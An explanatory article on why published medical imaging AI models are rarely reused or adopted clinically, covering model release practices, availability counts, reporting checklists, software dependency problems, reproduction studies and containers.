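# Why published medical imaging AI models are rarely reused or brought into clinical practice

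## What a published imaging AI model is, and what it means to reuse or translate it

An imaging AI model is a program, fitted to example images, that turns a new medical scan into an outline, a label, a measurement or an estimate of risk. Thousands of papers describe such models for computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, plain X-rays and microscope slides. A typical paper reports how well the model did on scans that its developers had set aside for testing. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) states the common view that most published models go unused by outside researchers and rarely reach clinical practice. Whether that is true, and why, depends a good deal on how "model" and "use" are defined.

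### From hospital scans to a working model

TotalSegmentator, a model that outlines organs, bones, muscles and blood vessels on CT, is a useful example because its developers described each stage and released the model for free. In *TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) started with scans from the archive of University Hospital Basel. Hospitals store scans in a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which delivers them to clinicians' viewers. The files are in DICOM, the format that almost every scanner produces. According to DICOM, the standard was first published in 1993 and billions of its images are now in clinical use.

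The team drew 1,368 CT series at random from that archive and excluded 164 because they showed arms or legs, had missing sections, or, in 40 cases, contained structures the annotator could not make out, often because disease had distorted them. This removed some of the hardest cases before any scoring began. Each of the remaining 1,204 series needed a correct outline of 104 structures. To avoid drawing them all by hand, the team outlined five patients, trained a rough model on them, corrected its drafts for more patients, and retrained it as the number of corrected scans grew. Where a public model for an organ already existed, the team reused it to make the first draft.

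The network starts as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with arbitrary numbers. It produces an outline for a training scan, and the training program measures how far that outline departs from the label, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this many thousands of times with different scans. The final numbers are the weights. Wasserthal and colleagues used scans from 1,082 patients for training, 57 to check progress during training, and 65 for the final test.

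Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, on a new scan. Preprocessing first puts the scan into the form used in training. For most research models, this includes converting it from DICOM to a simpler format; TotalSegmentator also resamples the scan to cubes 1.5 mm wide. The network then assigns every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) to one of the structures or to the background. On a workstation with a graphics card, this took 77 seconds for an abdomen and about three and a half minutes for a scan from head to knee. Another program can turn the outlines into measurements, such as the volume of the aorta.

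On the 65 test patients, the model reached a Dice score of 0.943. The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so two outlines of 100 voxels with 90 in common score 0.9. The score is sensitive to small differences at the border. A coarser version of TotalSegmentator, working at 3 mm, scored only 0.840, but it tied with the finer one on a second measure that ignores surface errors under 3 mm. The test outlines also began as machine drafts, which could have inflated the model's score. Wasserthal and colleagues argue that purely manual test outlines would have biased the result more, because they would have differed in style from the training outlines.

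### Outlines, labels and risks

A segmentation model outlines regions in an image. A classification model labels the whole image or a spot on it, for example as benign or malignant on a mammogram. A risk model estimates the chance of a future event. Radiomics is a method that can be used for more than one of these tasks. A program computes many numerical features of shape and texture from an outlined region, and a formula or classifier uses them to make a prediction.

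*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, recommends the Dice score for segmentation and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for labelling whole images. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ten diseased and ten healthy people form 100 such pairs. A model that ranks 85 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.85, while guessing gives 0.5.

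AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases by risk, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, even though every percentage the model gives a doctor changes. Hameed, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-research*, therefore distinguish discrimination (telling cases apart) from calibration (getting the individual probabilities right).

### A formula on the page, a file of weights

Some models fit into a line of print. The Mayo Clinic model estimates the probability that a solitary nodule in the lung is cancer, and *Use of PET/CT to aid clinical decision-making* gives it in full:

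x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoker + 1.3388 × earlier cancer outside the chest + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

The probability is 1/(1 + e^−x). Apart from age and diameter, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no; spiculation means spiky edges, and past smokers count as smokers. For a 65-year-old former smoker with no earlier cancer and a spiky 15 mm nodule in an upper lobe, x is 0.24 and the probability is 56%. If the nodule had smooth edges, the probability would be 31%. Running the model takes only a pocket calculator. *Pulmonary nodules*, a review, reports that the model's developers had data on 629 patients and that later tests by others gave good but variable results. *Accurate Diagnosis of High-Risk Pulmonary Nodules Using a Non-Invasive Epigenetic Biomarker Test* gives the same seven numbers and compares its own test with the formula,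 which only had to be copied to be reused.

Nobody can copy a deep network that way. It has millions of weights, which are useless without the network's particular arrangement of calculations, and it works properly only on images that have been preprocessed correctly. The paper describes the model, but the model itself is a file stored elsewhere, possibly on a disk in the developers' laboratory.

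Model availability therefore means different things for the two kinds of model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, count a model as available when outsiders have what they need to run it on new patients. For a regression model such as the Mayo Clinic's, they accept the formula, an equivalent chart, or the predictors with their coefficients. For a deep network, they require the weights and the inference code, unless the network has a standard design, in which case the weights are enough. Training code alone doesn't qualify, because without the original scans and settings it produces a different model whose accuracy nobody has measured. Regression papers can also fall short by leaving out the equation. Hameed and colleagues compare a model published this way to a recipe without quantities.

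### What counts as use

Reproducibility, in the narrow sense, means getting the same result again from the same model and data. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, call this exact reproducibility and list three other meanings: a compatible result in a fresh sample of similar patients, a similar result under different conditions such as other hospitals, and a stable measurement across two scans of one person. The last is the most common meaning in medical imaging, which causes some confusion. Testing for exact reproducibility shows whether a downloaded model behaves as its developers left it.

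Hameed and colleagues define external evaluation as applying a model's original variables and weightings, unaltered, to different patients from a different source. Most papers call this "external validation", but Hameed and colleagues avoid that phrase because it implies success, when the evaluation is meant to test whether the model works.

Reuse means that people other than the model's developers run it, for research or for care. Clinical translation is the model's move from research into routine care, and adoption is its actual use there. A licence to sell, a purchase order and an installed server come before adoption but do not guarantee it.

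A model can be widely cited, and so have some influence, without anyone reusing it. The 98 papers that Hameed and colleagues traced had drawn 4,224 citations but only six external evaluations. A cited model may not even be available, since researchers can cite a paper whose model weights were never shared outside the laboratory.

Suppose a hospital's research group downloads a model, confirms that it gives the right answer on the developers' sample scan, then tries it on local patients and finds its outlines useless. The model is available and reproducible, but it has failed an external evaluation. Running it for research technically counts as some reuse, because the group didn't develop it. The hospital will rightly take it no further.

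A lower score on outside data does not necessarily mean that a model failed. On 13 structures, TotalSegmentator scored 0.932 on its Basel test patients and 0.849 on a dataset from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. But a network trained on the Vanderbilt data scored only 0.839 there, so something about those scans or their labels made high scores hard for either model to reach. Because TotalSegmentator's developers ran the comparison themselves, it counts as external evaluation and not as reuse.

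The last case is a product that a hospital has bought but never switched on. A regulator has authorised it, and a survey of purchases would count it as a success, but its adoption is zero. A log of scans processed would show this, while a list of authorised products or customers would not.

### The claim and its two citations

Nürnberg and colleagues make their claim while introducing MHub.ai, a platform that packages published models to run in a uniform way. They list the obstacles outsiders face: inconsistent implementations, complicated installation, strict preprocessing, unclear configuration (the settings that govern a model's whole run), arbitrary output formats and thin documentation. They write that most published models therefore "remain unused by external researchers" and are "rarely translated into clinical practice". They cite two works for this statement, which makes two factual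 claims and attributes both to the obstacles.

One is a commentary by Seneviratne, Shah and Chu (2019), *Bridging the implementation gap of machine learning in healthcare*. Its subject is machine learning across all of health care, including models that work on patient records and never see an image. "Very few of these algorithms ever make it to the bedside", they write, and most end up in a "model graveyard". They give no count of algorithms, at the bedside or in the graveyard, and they don't discuss whether other researchers run published models. Their diagnosis is different as well. They want models whose output leads to some action, that are demonstrably safe, and that are worth their cost, and a model can fail on all of that and still install in one click. (In an appendix Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge these causes and explain that they chose to work on the technical ones.)

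The other, *Redefining Radiology* (Najjar, 2023), is a single-author narrative review of AI uses across the specialty, and it states that the work involved no new data. Its one figure on uptake, taken from another source, is that 30% of radiologists reported using AI clinically as of 2021. This figure measures the share of radiologists who use AI, not the share of published models in use. It could be high even if radiologists all used the same few commercial products and no models from the journals, or low even if many of those models were in use.

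Neither work measured uptake of published models. The claim may well be true, and people in the field evidently find it believable, but the evidence for it has to come from other studies.

Nürnberg and colleagues also describe the models differently across the paper. They refer to published models in the introduction, to publicly available ones in the discussion, few of which outsiders have "widely adopted", and to models from reputable journals under permissive licences in the appendix. These are three different populations. A model whose weights nobody released belongs only to the first, and the missing weights are enough to explain why outsiders don't use it. "Unused" is also a much stronger term than "not widely adopted", and Nürnberg and colleagues themselves name TotalSegmentator as a model that outside projects use.

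### Parts that someone can count

Between a paper and a patient lie several steps, and a model can stop at any of them.

| Step | What a study can measure | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Weights and inference code, or a complete formula, in public | Published models |
| Running | Installation, and the developers' own output on their sample scan | Released models |
| Correct input | Change in output when preprocessing or configuration differs | Models that run |
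| Accuracy elsewhere | Dice score or AUROC on another hospital's patients | Models that someone has tested |
| Reuse | Studies or services in which outsiders ran the model | Published or released models |
| Fitness for purpose | Soundness of the original study, and a clinical need for the output | Published models |
| Connection | Results that reach the clinician's viewer through the PACS | Models that a hospital tries to install |
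| Authorisation | Permission from a regulator | Products whose makers apply |
| Adoption | Share of suitable scans that the model processes | Hospitals, or scans |

These steps do not have to happen in order. A company can get its own model authorised without releasing anything, and a hospital can use a model it built itself for years without anyone outside using it.

Multiplying the pass rates in the right-hand column would not give the share of models that pass every step, because the studies draw on different populations and the steps are not independent. For example, a team that releases its weights may also be more likely to test carefully. The overlap between steps can be unclear even within a single set of models. In *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, a systematic review, 22.6% of models had an external evaluation, 20.2% had public code and 7.1%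 had a working public application. From these figures alone, the share with both an external evaluation and public code could be anything from none to 20.2%. The figures also do not measure how many of the models are used.

Use is also hard to measure. Wasserthal and colleagues reported that more than 4,500 researchers had downloaded TotalSegmentator, but download counts don't distinguish someone who ran the model on a thousand patients from someone who never opened the file. A hospital that uses a public model for its own planning may publish nothing about it. A recently released model has also had little time to be adopted.

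Hameed and colleagues argue that most models go unused because nobody evaluated them externally or because they failed when somebody did. If so, much of the non-use is deserved, and making models easier to install would do little to reduce it. The percentage of models that go unused would not, by itself, distinguish these models from accurate ones that nobody could get to run.

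## What papers release: code, trained weights and documentation

To judge an unused model, an outsider has to run it, which depends on what its developers released. Lee and colleagues cite a deep network by Weiss and colleagues, which estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from a chest X-ray, as an example of a full release. Weiss's team put sample images, preprocessing code and inference code in a public online repository, with a link to the weights.

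The preprocessing code prepares a new X-ray. The inference code then rebuilds the network, loads the weights and estimates a risk from the image. The sample images let new users test these steps on known input. This test is useful because the network still returns a number when an image is scaled wrongly, and that number may look reasonable.

Training code is the program that produced the weights. A hospital with its own labelled scans can use it to train a new model by the same method, but can't recreate the original model exactly. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the scans in random order. *Position*, a paper on reproducibility in machine learning (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), adds that some developers train several times and keep the best attempt. Even someone with the same code and scans would therefore probably end up with slightly different weights, and in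 medicine outsiders rarely have the same scans.

### Formulas that need software

A doctor can read the inputs to the Mayo Clinic formula off a chart and a scan. A radiomics formula looks much the same in print, but a program has to compute its inputs. The guidance for METRICS, a scoring system for radiomics papers, reprints a good example under *Item #30 “Model availability”*. The formula detects chronic inflammation of the bile ducts in children with a malformed duct junction, and it has eight terms and a constant. One of the terms is 0.772 times the skewness of the voxel values after a wavelet filter. To reproduce that value, an outsider needs a similar outline of the region, compatible software and the same settings.

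The guidance also gives hypothetical examples of failures that are easy to overlook in a paper. One paper names its four features but omits the coefficients. Another prints a nomogram (a chart on which a doctor adds up points) with an axis for a radiomics score that the paper never defines. A third attaches the model file but doesn't explain how to load it or what input it needs.

### How many models outsiders could run

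Lee and colleagues searched five leading clinical radiology journals for studies from 2022 and kept the 268 that both developed and evaluated a model. Two radiologists then checked what each study had made available.

| Type of model | Studies | Available models |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 120 | 88 (73.3%) |
| Deep learning | 113 | 13 (11.5%) |
| Other | 35 | 6 (17.1%) |
| All | 268 | 107 (39.9%) |

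The overall figure of 39.9% is misleading for neural networks because four fifths of the available models were regression models. Of the 113 deep learning papers, 100 lacked something an outsider needed to use the model. These omissions are enough to explain why most deep networks in these journals went unused, though they don't show that anyone would have wanted them.

Even the 73.3% figure is generous, because Lee and colleagues accepted a regression model if the paper listed its predictors with odds ratios or hazard ratios. These ratios are enough to rank patients by risk, but calculating a probability also requires the formula's constant or, in a survival model, the baseline risk over time. Some of the 88 models may therefore rank patients correctly but be unable to calculate any patient's probability.

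Lee and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included a model only if all its preprocessing ran on open-source software. The total fell from 107 to 63, or 23.5% of the models reviewed. The number of deep learning models fell only from 13 to 11 (9.7% of those reviewed), so 42 of the 44 excluded models were regression or other models. Even when a paper prints a model's formula, computing the inputs may require a commercial package or a program that exists only in the developers' laboratory.

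Deep learning studies with an external evaluation had available models more often (8 of 46) than those without (5 of 67). None of the 17 deep learning studies of plain X-rays and mammograms had an available model. These numbers are small, and the sample leaves out engineering journals such as *Medical Image Analysis*, where habits may differ. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the code ran, so at most 11.5% of the deep learning studies had a working model available.

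### A rule about code produces code

*Radiology* was the only one of the five journals that required authors to disclose code, and none required them to release the model. Of the 21 deep learning studies in *Radiology*, 14 shared code and 2 (9.5%) had available models. In the other four journals, 11 of 92 deep learning models (12.0%) were available. Requiring code apparently did not make models more available, and an external evaluation needs the model.

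The same pattern appears in radiomics. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 257 studies from 2021 and 2022. About half (128) gave the model's formula or coefficients, but only 20 shared code, 16 shared data or used public data, and 7 did both. Six of the 12 studies in *Radiology* shared code, compared with 7 of the 195 in *European Radiology*. The proportions that gave the formula or coefficients were similar, at 50% and 52% respectively.

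Neither study compared *Radiology* before and after its rule, and the two samples probably share some papers, so the studies are not two independent confirmations. Still, the gap is wide for code and almost nil for models, as one would expect if authors release only what the rule names. A rule meant to enable external evaluation should therefore name the weights and the inference code, and preferably a sample case with its correct output.

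Journals also have to check that the material a paper promises is there. Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues found two papers that said the supplement contained a model when it did not, and one whose "code" was only pseudocode, an outline that a computer cannot run.

Lee and colleagues doubt that stricter journal rules would be enough, because developers with commercial plans might post preprints instead, and no more models would be released. They suggest that authors who withhold a model should at least have to state why. This would take little effort and replace a lot of guesswork about motives.

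### Newer papers

Most other counts cover code but not weights. Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) examined 218 AI papers in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Lee and colleagues report that 73 of these shared code, but only 24 shared code that was replicable. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, covers medical prediction models of every kind, including many that don't use images.

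| Count | Papers | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | 218, from 2017–2021 | 34% |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | 257, from 2021–2022 | 8% |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | 371, from 2017–2024 | 17.5% |
| Sounack and colleagues | 3,967, up to August 2025 | 12.2% |

The rows don't form a trend, since each covers a different kind of paper. Within Sounack and colleagues' sample, the figure rose modestly, to 14.5% in 2024 and 15.8% in 2025. They suspect that their sample makes the field look better than it is, because it contains only papers that cite a reporting guideline. Their count also doesn't show how many repositories held weights, because their program skipped large files such as saved models.

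In machine learning more broadly, by contrast, sharing may be declining. Hicsonmez and colleagues tracked five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, and the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025. The share with weights also fell, though less sharply. Imaging researchers borrow many of their methods from this field and may also adopt some of its sharing practices.

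*OpenRad* (Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues, 2026) catalogues open radiology models from papers published up to December 2025. It is good evidence that there are many open projects to choose from, but it doesn't show what share of published models outsiders could run. The team kept 1,694 papers and dropped 704 for offering neither code nor a model. That would mean 71% shared something, which appears to contradict the evidence above. However, the team was looking for open models to catalogue and may well have favoured papers that advertise a repository. They also included preprints and computer science venues, and accepted papers that offered either code or a model.

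### Documentation and checklists

Even a complete repository can be hard to use if visitors don't know what the files are for. Sounack and colleagues used a language model to inspect 380 repositories and checked its judgements by hand on a small subset. About four fifths had a README, or introductory note, but only 52.1% had one that explained the purpose and the expected output. Of the 380 repositories, 37.1% included some data or a sample dataset, and only 35.3% had a licence. Without a licence, a hospital's lawyers can't be sure that staff may use the code. Another 38 links didn't work, typically because the repository was private, the address was malformed, or the link led to a user's profile page.

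RSNA runs ATLAS, a hub for standard index cards that describe AI models and datasets, and provides a tool that drafts a card from existing documents. Vrettos and colleagues could match only 27 of their 1,694 entries to an ATLAS card.

Reporting checklists are the older remedy. The main one for this field is CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which appeared in 2020 with 42 items. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, and their additions included an item on how the scanner acquired the images. The revised list also includes a statement on whether the software, trained model and data are available, though it seems a paper could satisfy this item by stating that none of them are.

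*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pools earlier reviews that scored 421 studies against the checklist's 2020 version. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. At least half of the studies did not analyze the cases their model got wrong, and at least half did not report patients' demographic and clinical characteristics. Compliance was higher after CLAIM appeared than before, but it has not risen since, and papers have become less likely to describe their preprocessing. Without that description, an outsider who has the weights has to guess the preprocessing steps.

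*Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the author instructions of 98 imaging journals as of September 2023. Only five journals mentioned a guideline specific to AI, and three of those required a completed checklist, while 75 recommended at least one guideline unrelated to modelling, such as those for clinical trials. According to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, only 7 of 117 radiomics papers reported using any checklist or quality score.

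The best sign that a checklist might change what authors release comes from TRIPOD, a guideline for papers on prediction models. The original checklist had no item on sharing code, but the 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, has one. Among papers from 2025 in Sounack and colleagues' sample, 29.7% of those that cited the update shared code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited the original. Across all years, 11.4% of papers citing the original shared code, so the recent rise comes almost entirely from papers that cite the update. The new item may have prompted authors to share their code, but it is just as possible that teams who already did so adopted the new guideline sooner.

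In this sample, code sharing was more common in journals with explicit instructions on code. In *npj Digital Medicine*, whose editors reserve the right to decline a manuscript if important code is unavailable, 57.1% of papers shared code. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers, 17 had none with shared code. However, journals with higher rates of sharing did not necessarily have better repositories.

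### Why developers hold models back

Of the 120 regression studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 32 did not report enough information for others to use the model. The most likely explanation is that the researchers didn't think to include it and no reviewer asked for it. Commercial plans may account for a few cases. Privacy can hardly be the reason, since a handful of coefficients reveals almost nothing about any patient, and neither can effort, since the missing information would have fit in a few lines.

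Commercial plans are a more serious obstacle to releasing deep networks. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that secrecy makes little sense in a published paper, because competitors can rebuild the work from a complete text, leaving the company only a little time ahead, while an incomplete text has little scientific value. This is a fair point about methods. They cite an attempt by Raff to rebuild 255 machine learning papers without looking at the authors' code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The argument is less convincing for medical imaging, where labelled scans are often harder to obtain than the method. A competitor with a perfect description still has to collect and outline a thousand scans, so a company that releases its weights gives away the benefit of that work.

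Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues would let authors delay release for a limited time to protect their intellectual property, and would have the journal withdraw or amend the paper if the release never came. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention that companies can already compromise by releasing the weights and inference code under a restrictive licence and keeping the training code private.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access* reports examples that the radiologist Tobias Penzkofer gave at a European congress in 2026. One team had removed patient details from the headers of its chest CT files, but a dose report that formed part of the image still showed the patient's full name. Software can also reconstruct a patient's face from a head CT. Penzkofer said that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth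 (2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion), and that one patient's record holds 50 to 105 bits.

Lee and colleagues describe the risk of identifying patients from a trained model as theoretical. They also mention that data protection requirements and medical device rules in Europe and the United States can restrict how a team distributes a model. A cautious hospital lawyer may well refuse to release the weights on those grounds. But privacy explains missing data much better than missing weights, and it does not explain missing inference code.

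Hicsonmez and colleagues also often hear more mundane reasons for not releasing code, such as that there was no time to tidy it or that the developer has left. They accept neither, arguing that if the code is a mess, the results may be too. In *Transparent reporting is central to reproducible radiological AI research*, White, Yaxley and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to teams leaving reporting until just before submission, when much of the detail has already been lost.

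Developers also get little reward for the effort of releasing a model. According to AuntMinnieEurope, journals reject studies that merely confirm an earlier result, so even if other researchers test a released model and confirm its results, their findings may not be published. In Hicsonmez and colleagues' conference sample, papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without. That may encourage some authors to share their code, although the difference could arise because better-known laboratories share more.

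It is hard to say how much each reason contributes. Lee and colleagues inferred their reasons from the setting, and Hicsonmez and colleagues drew on their own experience.

### Requests, demonstrations and evaluation servers

Many papers offer material "upon reasonable request". Under METRICS, such an offer scores zero for code, the same as a broken link, because access then depends on the author's decision, according to the guidance in *Item #29 “Code availability”*. One deep learning study in Lee and colleagues' sample made this kind of offer for its trained networks, which measure body composition on CT. Its authors replied helpfully when Lee and colleagues wrote to them, but access required a sharing agreement with limits on use and compliance with EU rules. Lee and colleagues did not count the model. Including it would have raised the deep learning figure from 11.5% to 12.4%. A score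 of zero seems harsh for a team that replies to requests, but readers can't tell in advance which teams will reply, or whether they still will in five years.

A demonstration is a web page where visitors can try the model and see its output while the developers keep the weights. Lee and colleagues recommend demonstrations for commercial models, and cite a company's page for its program that measures COVID-19 damage on lung CT. Such a page is enough to show that the model exists and to try it on a few cases, but it is poorly suited to an external evaluation on a thousand patients, particularly if the hospital has to send their scans to someone else's server. The company can also change the model behind the page or take the page down.

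When a study's data can't be shared, *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* recommends running the complete analysis on a small representative sample or a similar public dataset and releasing that worked example. Readers can then follow every step, although they can't confirm the study's own results.

The organisers of a benchmark with an evaluation server keep the correct answers for the test data secret. Developers submit their model's output, and the server computes the score. This makes it harder to tune a model to the answers and ensures that competing models are tested on the same cases. However, the score may not be that of the model described in the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe teams that raise their benchmark results with extra processing, such as averaging several models, and barely mention it in print. If a team submits only its output, the organisers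 also never receive the model.

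## Getting a released model to run on another computer

Even when a team has released everything an outsider needs, a researcher at another hospital usually downloads a collection of scripts in the programming language Python rather than a finished program that opens with a double click. The scripts rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code by other people, for much of the work. One library opens the scan, another resamples it, and a third does the network's arithmetic. The new computer needs all of them, in versions compatible with the scripts and each other, before the model can run.

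### What goes wrong

*Container-Based Clinical Solutions for Portable and Reproducible Image Analysis* (Matelsky, Kiar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a developer's script that adjusts the contrast of an MRI scan. The script works on the developer's machine, but on a new one Python stops at once because it can't find a library. The usual remedy is a requirements file, which lists the libraries for an installer to download.

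If a requirements file lists libraries without version numbers, the installer fetches the newest release of each one. Library developers regularly rename functions, remove old ones and change default settings, so the same file can build a different setup in 2026 than it did in 2022. Giving exact version numbers, known as pinning, reduces this problem, but many model developers don't supply a requirements file at all. Sounack and colleagues checked 35 code links by hand. Six led to nothing usable, and the team's accuracy figures suggest that only 8 of the other 29 repositories had a requirements file.

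Even if a developer pins the version of every library that a model uses directly, those libraries may accept a range of versions of the ones they depend on, as Nürnberg and colleagues point out. An update several levels down can then break the model or change its output. Changed output is worse than a crash because users may not notice it. Two libraries may also need incompatible versions of a third, so that no installation satisfies both. Pinning also blocks security fixes. Sometimes nobody knows the right versions, because developers add and remove packages as they work, and even the original developer may be unable to rebuild the setup.

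Most deep networks need a graphics card, or run very slowly without one. The deep learning library needs a matching release of CUDA (Nvidia's software for doing calculations on its graphics cards), and the card's driver has to support that release. A model from 2018 may depend on a library too old to work with a card bought in 2025.

Research code sometimes contains file paths (the addresses of files on a disk) that exist only on the developer's computer, so a new user has to find and replace each one. A programmer can usually do this in minutes, but a radiologist may not know how to fix the resulting error.

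The weights can also be unavailable. They are large files, so developers often keep them apart from the code and have the script download them when it first runs. That first run needs an internet connection, which a hospital computer that stores patient scans may not have. If the server has shut down, the model no longer works for anyone who hasn't saved a copy of the weights.

The best counts of how often such faults stop a program come from outside medicine. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a team that examined the code from nearly 300 machine learning papers on computer security and found that more than half of it could not run. Only a fraction of the code that did run gave the expected results. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study of a public research archive in which only 25% of files in the statistics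 language R ran at the first attempt. There seems to be no count of similar size for imaging models.

### A checklist for 316 papers

The closest substitute is a checklist study by Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2022), *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, which examined all 316 full papers from the first five years of Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL), a conference that has encouraged open research since it began. The study scored each code repository out of five, with one point each for a list of dependencies with exact versions, training code, evaluation code or a demonstration, the trained model, and documentation.

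| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 47 | 47 | 65 | 59 | 98 |
| Papers with a repository | 29.8% | 29.8% | 43.1% | 57.6% | 74.5% |
| Repositories with adequate dependency lists | 50.0% | 28.6% | 53.6% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Repositories with the trained model | 28.6% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Repositories with adequate documentation | 78.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
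| Average score out of five | 3.27 | 2.62 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.13 |

The share of papers with a repository rose from 30% to 75%, but the repositories got no better. Simkó and colleagues blame the lack of review, since the conference encouraged authors to link to their code but nobody checked the repositories. Thirteen repositories were empty or had broken links. Authors often promise at submission to release their code on publication, and some evidently never do. A month after the 2022 conference, authors had changed four of that year's nine empty repositories.

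Simkó and colleagues judged 22% of the papers repeatable. To pass, a paper had to use a public dataset, list its dependencies correctly and provide training code. These criteria suit training a similar model better than reusing the original. A repository can pass without any weights, while one with excellent weights and inference code fails if the training scans were private. The figure for trained models is more useful to someone who wants to run the original. In 2022 about 16% of MIDL papers supplied a trained model (21.9% of the 74.5% with a repository), not far above the 11.5% that Lee and colleagues found in clinical journals. MIDL is also a favourable sample for code sharing. Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues (2023) found in *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis* that only 5 of 80 deep learning papers in the *Journal of Digital Imaging*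 shared any code.

Simkó and colleagues did not run the code but name that as the next step. A reader with a checklist can see that a list of versions exists, but not whether those versions still install together. The 22% therefore probably overestimates the share of papers whose training code would run without repairs. However, a determined programmer can often repair a repository that fails the checklist.

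### Rebuilding ten prize-winning models

In 2017 the competition website Kaggle offered $1 million in prizes for programs that predict from a chest CT whether a patient will develop lung cancer within a year of the scan. Of the 1,972 teams that took part, 394 finished. The winners had to publish their code under an open licence, which removed the usual obstacle of unreleased code. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, got the ten prize-winning programs running again.

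The ten teams had built their programs on different frameworks, the large libraries that define and run neural networks. Most used TensorFlow, but three used Theano. Two years after the contest, *ModelHub.AI* (Hosny, Schwier and colleagues, 2019) listed Theano among frameworks no longer under active major development. The programs also needed particular versions of customised packages, many of which didn't work with current releases. Yu and colleagues documented what each program required, rebuilt it from source and stored the result in a container. Specialists can evidently get three-year-old models running again, but Yu and colleagues don't report how long this took or give new scores to show whether the rebuilt programs perform as well as the originals.

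A program that runs can still predict badly. Kaggle scored the entries by log-loss:

log-loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of patients, p is the predicted probability of cancer, and y is 1 for a patient who developed it and 0 for one who didn't. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for every patient scores 0.69. On the final test set of 506 patients, the ten winners scored between 0.400 and 0.441. On an earlier test set of 198 patients, two of the ten had scored worse than 0.69. The final scans were more recent and had thinner slices, which may partly explain the improvement. A hospital with older scans could install one of these programs successfully and still get useless predictions.

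### Three methods in four hours

Felsner, Kafali and colleagues (2026), in *A Master Class on Reproducibility*, gave a similar task to seven master's students at the Technical University of Munich. The students formed three teams, and each team picked a paper on MRI reconstruction, in which a network builds an image from incomplete scanner signals so that the scan can be shorter. They had four hours to recreate one figure. The instructors had chosen the six papers on offer because their code, data and trained weights were supposed to be public, so the students had a large advantage over someone who picks a paper at random.

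Two teams succeeded. One worked with a method called MoDL and had time to test it on signals with different gaps. The software ran normally, but with an unfamiliar pattern of gaps and far less signal, the similarity of its images to the true images was 0.52 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.92 in the original setting. The other team found that its method, HUMUS-Net, could process data from several receiver coils but not from a single coil, although the README suggested that it could process both.

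The third team had many of the problems listed above. The requirements file gave no versions, so the installer fetched newer libraries and the code failed on outdated functions. The README offered little guidance, and parts of the code were missing or were only placeholders. The method fits a new network to each scan, which takes three to five hours according to the original paper. After 11 hours, the students' run was about half finished and the error was still very large. When the team wrote to the developers, they replied that nobody actively maintained the code any more, recommended older versions of the libraries and offered to help, but the course had no time for that.

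The students might well have succeeded with another week and that help. But a researcher who wants to compare five models before choosing one is unlikely to spend a week on each. Felsner and colleagues attribute the two successes to clear instructions and complete lists of libraries, which is plausible, though three papers are too few to establish it.

### Containers

Yu and colleagues' remedy, the container, deals with most installation problems. The developer writes a recipe that starts from a clean operating system and lists every installation step. Docker, the most common container software, carries out the steps once and saves a frozen copy of the whole setup. Other people need to install only Docker to download and run the copy. A virtual machine can do the same by simulating an entire computer, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container, which shares the core of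 the host's operating system.

Many developers share only the recipe, which is easy to confuse with the frozen copy. Each user then has to repeat the installation, which installs the latest release of any library without a fixed version. Matelsky and colleagues warn that the result can differ from the developer's own container even though the recipe is the same.

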